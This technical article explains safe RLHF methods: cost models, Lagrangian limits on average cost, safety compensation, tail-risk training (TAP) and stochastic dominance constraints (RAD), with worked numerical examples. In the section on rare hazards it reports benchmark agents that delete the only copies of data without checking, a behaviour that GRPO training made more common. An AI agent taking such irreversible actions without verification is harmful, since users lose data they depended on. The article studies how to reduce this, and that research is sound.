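# Stochastic dominance constraints in place of expected-cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning from human feedback

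## How safe RLHF trains a model with a reward score and a cost score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant of the same name that gives each response a reward score for helpfulness and a cost score for harm. Training maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. However, the average can meet the limit even if a few responses are very harmful. To address this, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposed Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint that compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. RAD keeps most of the rest of Safe RLHF.

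### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict text by training on a very large corpus. Such a model continues a prompt, which is not quite the same as answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

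The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue training the model on them. For *InstructGPT*, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the starting model was GPT-3 and hired labelers wrote the responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the fine-tuned model is a policy π, a rule that gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x), given a prompt x. Developers usually also keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference policy, π_ref, and compare the policy with it during later training.

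The second stage turns human preferences into a number. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model r(x, y), usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single score, then learns to predict their choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

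Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. This does not matter when the aim is to prefer better responses to worse ones, but it is a problem when setting a limit on a score.

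In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Pushed without restraint, this goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and the policy drifts towards responses that score well only because of the copy's errors. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

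maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference did incurs a penalty of 2.3β. With β at 0.1, the value in the RAD experiments, the penalty is 0.23 reward points. A small improvement in reward can therefore offset a modest drift from the reference, but a response that the reference would almost never have written needs a much higher reward to offset its penalty.

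RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as Lambert describes.

### Why two scores

A single reward has to cover everything people want from a response, and sometimes they want incompatible things. Dai and colleagues give the example of the question of how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. An annotator who can choose only one response has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will decide differently.

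The Safe RLHF team tested whether asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately improves the data. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and under 80% of the combined ones. These are real improvements, but the safety labels are still a noisy source for a harm score, since annotators agreed on them only about two times in three.

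Annotators first label each response safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Annotators then rank the two responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model as before. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model c(x, y) with the same Bradley-Terry formula, except that the more harmful response counts as the winner, so more harmful responses get higher costs.

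Rankings alone don't fix the zero of the cost scale, for the reason given above, so Safe RLHF uses the safe and unsafe labels to fix it. It assigns a cost of zero to an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. It then treats every response labelled unsafe as more harmful than this one, and every response labelled safe as less harmful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with cost c has probability σ(c) of being unsafe, which is 88% at a cost of 2, 50% at zero and 12% at −2. The training loss gains a corresponding term for each labelled response, −log σ(s · c), where s is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe.

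In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model gave 95.6% of test responses a cost whose sign matched their safety label, and in the next two rounds about 85%. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings interfere with the labels. A prompt with k responses supplies k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and they construct a case with only five responses in which one labeled safe ends up with a positive cost. Some later work drops the label terms. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train their cost model on rankings alone and still treat zero as the border of harm, although a pure ranking loss does not determine where that border is. Reading a cost above zero as unsafe is therefore well founded for the original design but less so elsewhere.

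### Training against a limit

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint that one would naturally ask for: every response to every prompt has a cost of zero or less. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, which works from averages over samples, and put an average in its place. With the penalty for drift included, the problem is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

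The second part, the expected-cost constraint, keeps the average cost at or below a limit τ. Safe RLHF set τ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third, so the later rounds required an average cost some way inside the safe region.

Gradient-based training cannot handle a hard limit directly, so Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on cost. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the price moves until the limit holds. One round of training runs as follows:

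1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses from the current policy, two per prompt in the original experiments.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Update the policy so that responses with a high r − λc become more probable and those with a low one less probable, with the penalty for drift still in force. The original work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.
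4. Compare the average cost with τ. If it is above the limit, raise λ; if it is below, lower λ, but never past zero.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has reward 4 and cost 3, while a refusal has reward 1 and cost −3. At λ = 0.2, reward minus λ times cost is 3.4 for the answer and 1.6 for the refusal, so training favours the answer. At λ = 1 the values are 1 and 4, so training favours the refusal. If the model gives too many answers like the first one, the average cost rises above τ and λ increases, eventually passing 0.5, where the two responses tie and training begins to favour the refusal.

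*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, gives the simplest rule for step 4. The rule subtracts the limit from the measured average harm, multiplies the difference by a step size, and adds the result to λ, keeping λ between zero and a cap. With a step size of 0.5, a harm limit of 0.10 and a measured average of 0.16, λ rises by 0.03. Safe RLHF instead updates the logarithm of λ and uses a moving average of recent costs, since a single batch gives a noisy estimate.

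Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the average cost of the best policy for each λ never rises as λ grows. They also show that if λ is positive at the solution, the average cost there equals the limit τ exactly.

Dai and colleagues also tried fixing the weight on the cost score in advance, at seven values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the two moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than an adjustable λ in comparisons that GPT-4 judged. Over three rounds of the full method, the share of responses that human annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the team's own set of evaluation prompts.

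The multiplier λ also adjusts late, so the policy can exceed the limit for a while. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed a method of this kind exceed the limit repeatedly during training. Their alternative keeps every intermediate policy within the limit with high probability. Pandit and colleagues instead apply a fixed penalty whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Both proposals change how training enforces the constraint, but the constraint is still on average cost.

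The expected-cost form remains the usual choice, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as "the standard constrained RLHF objective". Han sets two such limits, capping the average probabilities of harmful assistance and of refusing a legitimate request at 0.10 each. With these limits, the rate of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under ordinary training without limits.

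Han reached that figure only after correcting the scorer, because step 4 depends on the scorer's average being right. A scorer can rank responses well and still get their average level wrong. On harmless prompts, one openly available scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. The multiplier for refusals kept rising even though the model hardly refused anything, and the harm limit had much less effect.

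### The distribution behind the average

A policy's cost distribution is the distribution of cost-model scores across its responses to many prompts, with one response sampled per prompt. It depends on the prompts as well as the policy, so the same policy has different cost distributions on everyday and adversarial questions. The expected-cost constraint limits only the mean of this distribution.

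Ten responses are enough to show the other quantities that matter here. Sorted from lowest to highest, their costs might be:

| Cost | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of responses at or below this cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The cumulative distribution function F(c) gives the fraction of responses whose cost is at most c. In the table, half the responses have a cost of −5 or less, so F(−5) = 0.5. Eight of the ten have a cost of zero or less, so F(0) = 0.8. The other two have positive costs, which makes them unsafe by Safe RLHF's convention.

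For a fraction q, the quantile function Q(q) gives the smallest cost c for which F(c) is at least q, so at least a fraction q of responses have a cost of Q(q) or less. In the table, the median Q(0.5) is −5 and Q(0.9) is 1. The average cost equals the average of Q(q) over all values of q between 0 and 1, so a limit on the average cost constrains the quantiles only through their average.

The tail is the highest-cost part of the distribution, and where it starts is a choice. The worst 10% of these responses is the single response with a cost of 10, and the worst 20% also includes the one with a cost of 1.

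The costs of real models' responses vary widely. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. A supervised fine-tuned model had an average cost of 10.6 with a spread of 19.7. The model from the first round of Safe RLHF had an average of −11.6 and a spread of 10.1, nearly as large as the average's distance from zero. The ten costs in the table average −3, which satisfies the limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds even though one response has a cost of 10.

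## What a limit on average cost leaves uncontrolled

Consider a reference policy with ten equally likely costs, from −20 to 20. Their average is 0, and four of the ten are above zero and therefore unsafe. Three other policies, A, B and D, each have an average of −12, but they get there in different ways:

| Policy | Ten equally likely costs | Average | Worst cost | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
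| Reference | −20, −15, −10, −5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| A | −20 nine times, 60 once | −12 | 60 | 1 |
| B | −12 ten times | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| D | −32, −27, −22, −17, −12, −12, −7, −2, 3, 8 | −12 | 8 | 2 |

With the limit τ at −10, A, B and D all satisfy Safe RLHF's expected-cost constraint. B never gives an unsafe response. D lowers each of the reference's costs by 12 points, so its worst response has a cost of 8, compared with 20 for the reference and 60 for A. Someone who mainly fears a rare disaster might well prefer the reference to A, even though A's average cost is 12 points lower.

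Once a policy's average cost is below the limit, the multiplier λ falls and training focuses on reward. While λ is positive, training still penalizes A's response with a cost of 60, but only in proportion to that cost, so lowering it by one point improves the average as much as lowering a cost of −20 by one point.

In Safe RLHF, a response with cost c has probability σ(c) of being unsafe, so equal changes in cost can change that probability by very different amounts. Lowering a refusal's cost from −12 to −20 reduces its probability of being unsafe from 6 in a million to 2 in a billion, a difference too small to notice. In the average, however, that reduction offsets an increase in another response's cost from −4 to 4, which raises its probability of being unsafe from 2% to 98%.

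### Why the average does not bound the tail

An average can limit a tail if the values are never negative. Markov's inequality gives the limit for any positive level a:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

If non-negative costs average 3, at most 3% of them can reach 100, because a larger share would push the average above 3 by itself.

Safe RLHF assigns negative costs to safe responses, and these can offset the high costs of unsafe ones. Without a lower bound on costs, a limit on the average therefore doesn't limit how common or how large high costs can be. For example, one response in 100 can cost 1,000 while the average stays at −12 if the other 99 cost about −22 each.

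If costs have a floor, a limit on their average also limits the share of high-cost responses, though only weakly. Suppose no cost can be lower than −20 and the average is −12. Adding 20 to every cost makes them all non-negative and raises the average to 8. By Markov's inequality, at most 8/80, or 10%, of responses can then have an original cost of 60 or more. Policy A reaches this bound exactly. With the same floor and average, almost 40% of responses could be unsafe.

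Even for non-negative costs, where Markov's inequality bounds the probability of large values, two distributions with the same average can have very different tails. An exponential distribution with an average of 3 exceeds x with probability e^(−x/3). A Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and index 1.5 also has an average of 3, but it exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5). The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

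| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| 90% of draws are below | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 99% of draws are below | 13.8 | 21.5 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | about 3 in 10^15 | 1 in 1,000 |

The Pareto distribution looks safer than the exponential, judging by 90% of its draws. Its greater risk appears only in rare draws, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that even rare worst-case outputs will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion responses a day, Pareto costs would exceed 100 about a million times daily, while exponential costs would do so about once in 800 years.

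A heavy tail also makes the average itself hard to measure. In the Pareto case, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 100, and these draws account for a tenth of the average. A training batch of 128 responses has an 88% chance of containing none of them. Most batches therefore tend to understate the average cost, and λ rises too little until a very high-cost response appears.

Chittepu and colleagues give heavy tails and rare catastrophes as reasons for RAD to constrain more than the average cost. Only measurement can show how heavy the tail of a real model's costs is. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) argues that, for fixed inputs and a fixed risk score, the shape of the tail is a property of the model, so training can change it. A measurement taken before training may therefore be a poor guide to the tail afterwards. Testing on ordinary prompts may not help either, because a model's behavior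 on them may be almost useless for predicting how it handles unusual ones.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "safety compensation" for what happens in policy A, where the low costs of safe responses cancel out the high costs of unsafe ones. In the paper's smallest example, the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

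Peng and colleagues then looked for the effect in training. They picked sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model, had different average costs before training. On one set, the average was already below zero, yet nearly half the responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF brought little improvement there because the constraint already held. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few responses under their method.

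That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost c with its positive part, max(c, 0). A safe response counts as zero however low its cost, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. RePO requires the average positive part to be zero, which is possible only if every response is safe. In the ten-cost example, the average positive part is 5 for the reference, 6 for A, 0 for B and 1.1 for D. By this measure, A is worse than the reference.

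RePO changes the training step accordingly:

1. Split each batch into safe and unsafe responses, using the sign of the cost.
2. For the safe responses, train on reward alone.
3. For the unsafe ones, train on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on the same scale.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the batch's average positive part, up to a cap. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this λ never falls.

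Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B. The cost model used in training scored the responses to one set of test prompts. GPT-4o judged responses to about 500 prompts, most from other test sets.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
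| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama3.2-3B result for Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Peng and colleagues set the limit to 0 and the average cost reached −6.92, well within the constraint, yet almost a quarter of the responses were unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods' average costs differ by only 1.35 points, but 9.4% of responses are unsafe under Safe RLHF and 3.9% under RePO. Helpfulness, as measured by average reward from the reward model, rose slightly under RePO for both models and fell under Safe RLHF.

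The Alpaca-7B comparison is less controlled than it looks, because it uses the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues released, which they trained with their own settings. The policies were also scored by the same cost model they were trained against. GPT-4o's ranking of the two methods makes it less likely that RePO merely exploited the cost model's errors, although GPT-4o rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did.

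These percentages all measure how many responses are unsafe, not how bad they are. RePO's own measure accounts for severity and stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it is still an average, so until every response is safe, a few severe harms can count the same as many mild ones. For example, ten responses with a cost of 6 each have the same average positive part as policy A's nine safe responses and one with a cost of 60.

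### Rare hazards in ordinary tasks

Safe RLHF deals largely with prompts that invite harm. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied agents that carry out harmless requests by calling software tools. In a small share of episodes, a hidden fact makes the obvious way of doing the job an irreversible mistake. For example, a user asks an agent to retire three old pricing tables, which the agent can delete in a single call. In 10% of episodes, the tables hold the only copies of 1,126 prices. The agent would discover this if it checked before deleting them.

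Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 such tasks, and the hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. An agent earns reward for completing the task and loses a little for each tool call and each check. A catastrophe replaces the whole reward with a negative number, typically about −0.7. Checking therefore reduces the reward slightly in every episode but prevents a large loss in a few.

The usual training algorithm here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same request and computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable.

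Suppose a group has ten attempts. Eight act directly and succeed, with a reward of 1. One checks first and gets 0.8. One acts directly, hits the hazard and gets −0.7. The nine direct attempts average 0.81, slightly more than the check. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.37, the check −0.02 and the attempt that hit the hazard −2.98. The advantages of the nine direct attempts sum to just above zero, so training makes checking slightly rarer.

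Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), the alternative that Dong and colleagues propose, replaces the average reward with the entropic risk:

R_β = (1/β) · log E[e^(βr)], with β = −2

Because β is negative, the exponential is largest for the lowest rewards, and they dominate the result. R_β is the guaranteed reward that a user with this degree of risk aversion would accept in exchange for the gamble. In training, TAP first standardizes the rewards within each group as GRPO does, writing z for the result. Each of the G attempts then gets a weight and an advantage:

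wᵢ = e^(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βzⱼ), advantage = 1 − G · wᵢ

In the group of ten, the successes now get 0.99 each, the check gets 0.97 and the catastrophe gets −8.88. The values for the nine direct attempts add up to −0.97, so training makes checking more common.

The standardization keeps the risk aversion from fading. During training, attempts at the same request and their rewards become more alike, so exponential weights on the raw rewards would become nearly equal. When Dong and colleagues left out the standardization, Gemma-3-4B, one of their three models, caused harm in 99.6% of hazardous SafeTask episodes, compared with 56.9% under full TAP.

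TAP puts its weight on the worst attempt in each group, which may be the check when no hazard occurs. This matters little with groups of 32, the size used in the experiments, because at a hazard rate of 10%, about 97% of such groups include at least one hazardous episode.

A simpler remedy would be to keep GRPO and penalize catastrophes more. Dong and colleagues multiplied all negative rewards by 4 and by 8, and Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 98.6% and 94.3% of hazardous episodes. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows with the penalty, so most of the increase cancels out. However large the penalty, the advantage of a single catastrophe in a group of G attempts can't go below −√(G − 1), which is −5.6 for 32 attempts. Attempts that check first also still get a slightly lower advantage than direct attempts that succeed. The problem comes more from GRPO's scaling than from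 the use of averages, because with unscaled rewards a large enough penalty would make checking the better choice on average.

The next table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which each agent caused harm. CAPE-Bench is a public benchmark that Dong and colleagues adapted to the same design. Lagrangian GRPO adds a limit on the rate of harm, with a multiplier that grows while the agent exceeds the limit.

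| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | GRPO | Lagrangian GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask | Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask | OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask | Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench | Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench | OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench | Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

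GRPO made every agent more harmful than before training, while TAP made every agent less harmful. The agents did not become less harmful by giving up on their tasks. On SafeTask, Qwen3-8B completed 99.0% of the hazard-free episodes under TAP and 99.7% under GRPO. But TAP is far from solving SafeTask. Qwen3-8B still did harm in about 8% of all episodes, hazardous or not, compared with about 12% under GRPO.

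GRPO was almost certain to fail because Dong and colleagues kept a task in SafeTask only if acting directly earned more on average than the best safe path but did clearly worse in the worst quarter of outcomes. The experiment therefore shows what training on an average does when the option with the better average has the worse tail, but not how often that happens in real work.

The Lagrangian results bear most directly on Safe RLHF but are also the hardest to interpret. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which scores each attempt 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and keeps the average score below a rate the user chooses. That rate was 1% in the paper's gridworld and driving tests. Dong and colleagues describe the constraint but give no value for the limit in their account of the training setup.

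The missing number matters a great deal. Hazards occur in only 12.4% of SafeTask episodes, so with a limit of, say, 15% over all episodes, an agent could do harm at every opportunity and still comply. If the limit was 1%, the trained agents were far above it and the multiplier had failed to enforce the constraint in the 40 training steps, which would be a problem with the optimization, not the constraint. An agent that kept its harm rate below 1% would be much safer than any of the SafeTask agents in the table. A limit on how often harm occurs is a chance constraint, one of the alternatives to a limit on average cost that a later section compares.

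### When an average is enough

Sometimes the choice with the best average also has the best worst case. Dong and colleagues tested this with a simulation of maize farming in which one of seven planting dates was best on both measures. GRPO chose that date with probability 98.8% and TAP with probability 99.5%. They argue that ordinary safety training is similar because complying with an inherently harmful request does harm every time, so the average already favors refusing. This holds for each request taken alone, but safety compensation happens across requests, when low costs on some prompts offset high costs on others. It can therefore occur even if no single request has a random outcome.

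An average is also the right measure when losses and gains offset one another. In another test, the choices were the US stock market, Treasury bills and cash, with returns from 1927 to 2025. GRPO settled on stocks, for an expected return of 12.2% a year, while TAP selected Treasury bills with probability 99.8%, for 3.3%. Someone investing over several decades can make up for bad years with good ones, so TAP's selection is expensive for them. An average also works for computing bills or small delays that all fall on one company. But a customer who has lost the only copy of some data gains nothing from the episodes that went well, so an average is not the right measure of that harm.

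The average cost can be used to estimate the tail if the tail is light and the standard deviation is known. Liu and colleagues found an average of −11.6 and a standard deviation of 10.1 for the first-round Safe RLHF model. A normal distribution with those values has 12.5% of its area above zero, not far from the 9.4% of responses that Peng and colleagues counted as unsafe for the released model. With the same standard deviation, the average would have to be about −31 for only one response in 1,000 to be unsafe. With a standard deviation of 4, an average of about −12 would be enough. The expected-cost constraint does not limit the standard deviation, so the same τ can correspond to very different rates of harm.

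## First-order stochastic dominance: comparing whole cost distributions

A limit on average cost restricts only the mean, while first-order stochastic dominance compares two cost distributions at every level of cost. A trained policy is safer than the reference policy in this sense if, for every threshold, its cost is no more likely to exceed that threshold than the reference policy's cost. RAD starts from this requirement, which statisticians and economists had used for decades before anyone applied it to language models.

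### Three ways to state the condition

Let C be the cost of a response from the trained policy and C_ref the cost of a response from the reference, each to a randomly drawn prompt. The trained policy is safer in the first-order sense if it meets any one of these conditions, and it then meets all three:

- Thresholds: P(C > t) ≤ P(C_ref > t) for every cost t.
- Quantiles: Q(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every fraction q between 0 and 1.
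- Rescalings: E[u(C)] ≤ E[u(C_ref)] for every non-decreasing function u, provided both averages exist.

The same curve shows what fraction of responses fall at or below a cost threshold and what cost corresponds to a given quantile. In the ten-cost example, 90% of the reference's responses cost 15 or less. A policy that meets the threshold condition also keeps at least 90% of its responses at or below 15, so its 90% quantile can't be above 15. The same reasoning applies at every other fraction, and it also works in reverse, from quantiles to thresholds.

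The quantile condition implies the rescaling condition. If we sort each policy's ten costs and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest, the quantile condition means that each of the trained policy's costs is no higher than its partner. A non-decreasing function keeps every pair in that order, so it keeps the averages in that order too. For continuous distributions, the pairs are Q(q) and Q_ref(q) with q drawn at random. Finally, the rescaling condition implies the threshold condition because u can be a step function that is 0 up to t and 1 above it, and the average of that function is P(C > t).

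The rescaling condition makes dominance a bundle of infinitely many expected-cost constraints. Each one rescales harm in its own way and uses the reference's average on that scale as its limit. Here are five of them, applied to the reference and to policies A, B and D from the previous section:

| Rescaled cost u(c) | Reference | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (the ordinary average) | 0 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
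| max(c, 0) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| σ(c), the probability of being unsafe | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 if c is above 20, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if c is above −15, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Only D is at or below the reference in every row. It would be in any further row too, because each of its ten costs is 12 points below the reference's cost of the same rank. A fails because its worst response costs 60, while the reference's worst costs 20. B fails because the reference's two safest responses cost −20 and −15, while B has nothing below −12. So the condition rules out B, whose responses are all safe, and admits D, which has two unsafe responses out of ten.

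Economics texts usually compare returns, where more is better, and call the variable with the larger values dominant. Chittepu and colleagues apply the same convention to costs, so the dominant variable is the more harmful one. In their notation, the reference dominates the trained policy when the trained policy is safer.

### Rescaling and ranking

Any increasing rescaling of the cost score preserves dominance. It changes the numbers but not the order of the responses, so a quantile that was lower than the reference's stays lower. But it can change which average is lower. Dividing all negative costs by 20 and leaving positive costs alone moves A's average from 12 points below the reference's to slightly above it (5.1 against 4.75). D's average is still lower than the reference's, at 0.4.

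This is useful for RAD because Chittepu and colleagues train its cost model only on rankings, which don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Moving the zero changes what a limit such as τ = −10 requires, but it shifts both cost distributions equally, so whether one dominates the other doesn't change.

This protection is incomplete because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Their rankings don't determine whether an answer about explosives should have a higher cost than an answer about tax fraud. A cost model could add a different constant for each prompt and predict the annotators' choices equally well. Because the cost distribution pools all prompts, these constants can change the order of responses across prompts and therefore whether dominance holds.

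First-order dominance is also only a partial order, and for many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other. Of the six pairs among the reference, A, B and D, it ranks only D against the reference. It can never rank two different distributions with the same average, because a distribution that is lower at some quantiles and higher at none also has a lower average.

First-order dominance can rank two normal distributions only if they have the same standard deviation, since otherwise the wider one extends further in both directions. If costs followed normal distributions with the averages and standard deviations that Liu and colleagues measured, their Safe RLHF model would have a lower cost than their fine-tuned model at every quantile except the lowest 1%, where the fine-tuned model's costs are below −35. The Safe RLHF model would therefore fail the strict test despite being much safer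 overall, because of differences among the safest responses, which matter least. Chittepu and colleagues say they relaxed the condition in RAD because it gives only a partial ordering.

### Second-order dominance

A weaker ordering avoids this problem by adding up costs from the worst response downwards. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst given fraction of responses. The trained policy is safer in the second-order sense if its CVaR is no higher than the reference's at every level, from the single worst response to the whole distribution. With ten equally likely costs, one compares the averages of the worst one, the worst two and so on up to all ten. Some of these are:

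| Average cost of the | Reference | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst 10% | 20 | 60 | −12 | 8 |
| worst 20% | 17.5 | 20 | −12 | 5.5 |
| worst 50% | 10 | −4 | −12 | −2 |
| whole distribution | 0 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

B and D now both pass, while A still fails in its worst 20%. B's lack of very low costs no longer counts against it, because those costs enter the comparison last, when B already has a large advantage. The ordering also ranks more pairs, four of the six. B is safer than A, D and the reference.

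Second-order dominance, like first-order dominance, can be defined through rescalings of the cost. It requires E[u(C)] ≤ E[u(C_ref)] for every non-decreasing convex function u, which is why mathematicians call it the increasing convex order. A convex function never gets less steep, so an extra point of cost counts at least as much on a harmful response as on a mild one. Texts about returns use concave functions instead, and *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) shows how changing the sign of the variables converts one form into the other. For losses, *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) describes first-order dominance as a comparison of every quantile and second-order dominance as a comparison of every CVaR.

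Second-order dominance over a reference also guarantees that no spectral risk measure of cost is higher than the reference's. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles in which the weights never fall as cost rises. Any such weighting can be built by combining uniform weightings, each covering all the quantiles above some level. The average under each uniform weighting is a CVaR, so a spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs. If no CVaR is higher than the reference's, then no spectral risk measure is either. The converse holds because CVaR is a spectral risk measure.

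The title of RAD's paper includes "Universal Spectral Risk Control", which second-order dominance would be enough to provide. First-order dominance also controls each quantile separately, including the low ones that B fails on.

Stochastic dominance also has higher orders, each less restrictive than the one before, as Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025) explain in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*. In the limit, the comparison uses only the worst possible outcomes, which are 20 for the reference, 60 for A, −12 for B and 8 for D.

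### Which order suits safety

B is the best argument for second-order dominance. All of its responses are almost certainly safe, so it hardly matters that the reference is sometimes even safer. A policy that gives the same plain refusal to every dangerous request could have a similar cost distribution, and a safety constraint that rules out such a policy does so for reasons other than safety.

But second-order dominance lets a policy trade severe harms for a larger number of moderate ones. For example, suppose policy E has ten responses, with costs of −20, −15 and −10 for three of them and 6 for each of the other seven. Its worst response costs 6, compared with 20 for the reference, and its CVaR is lower at every level. Yet seven of its ten responses are unsafe, compared with four for the reference. First-order dominance rules E out because it caps the share of responses whose cost exceeds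 each threshold, including zero.

Whether E is an improvement depends on what the cost numbers measure. The trade may be a good one if a cost of 20 means far more damage than a cost of 6. In Safe RLHF, however, cost is the log-odds that a response is unsafe. Costs of 6 and 20 both mean "almost certainly unsafe", and the gap between them reflects the cost model's confidence at least as much as the size of the harm. E is clearly worse than the reference on the average probability of being unsafe, which is 0.70 for E and 0.50 for the reference. Second-order dominance doesn't prevent this because it is preserved only under increasing, convex rescalings, and σ(c), which converts cost to probability, flattens out at high costs.

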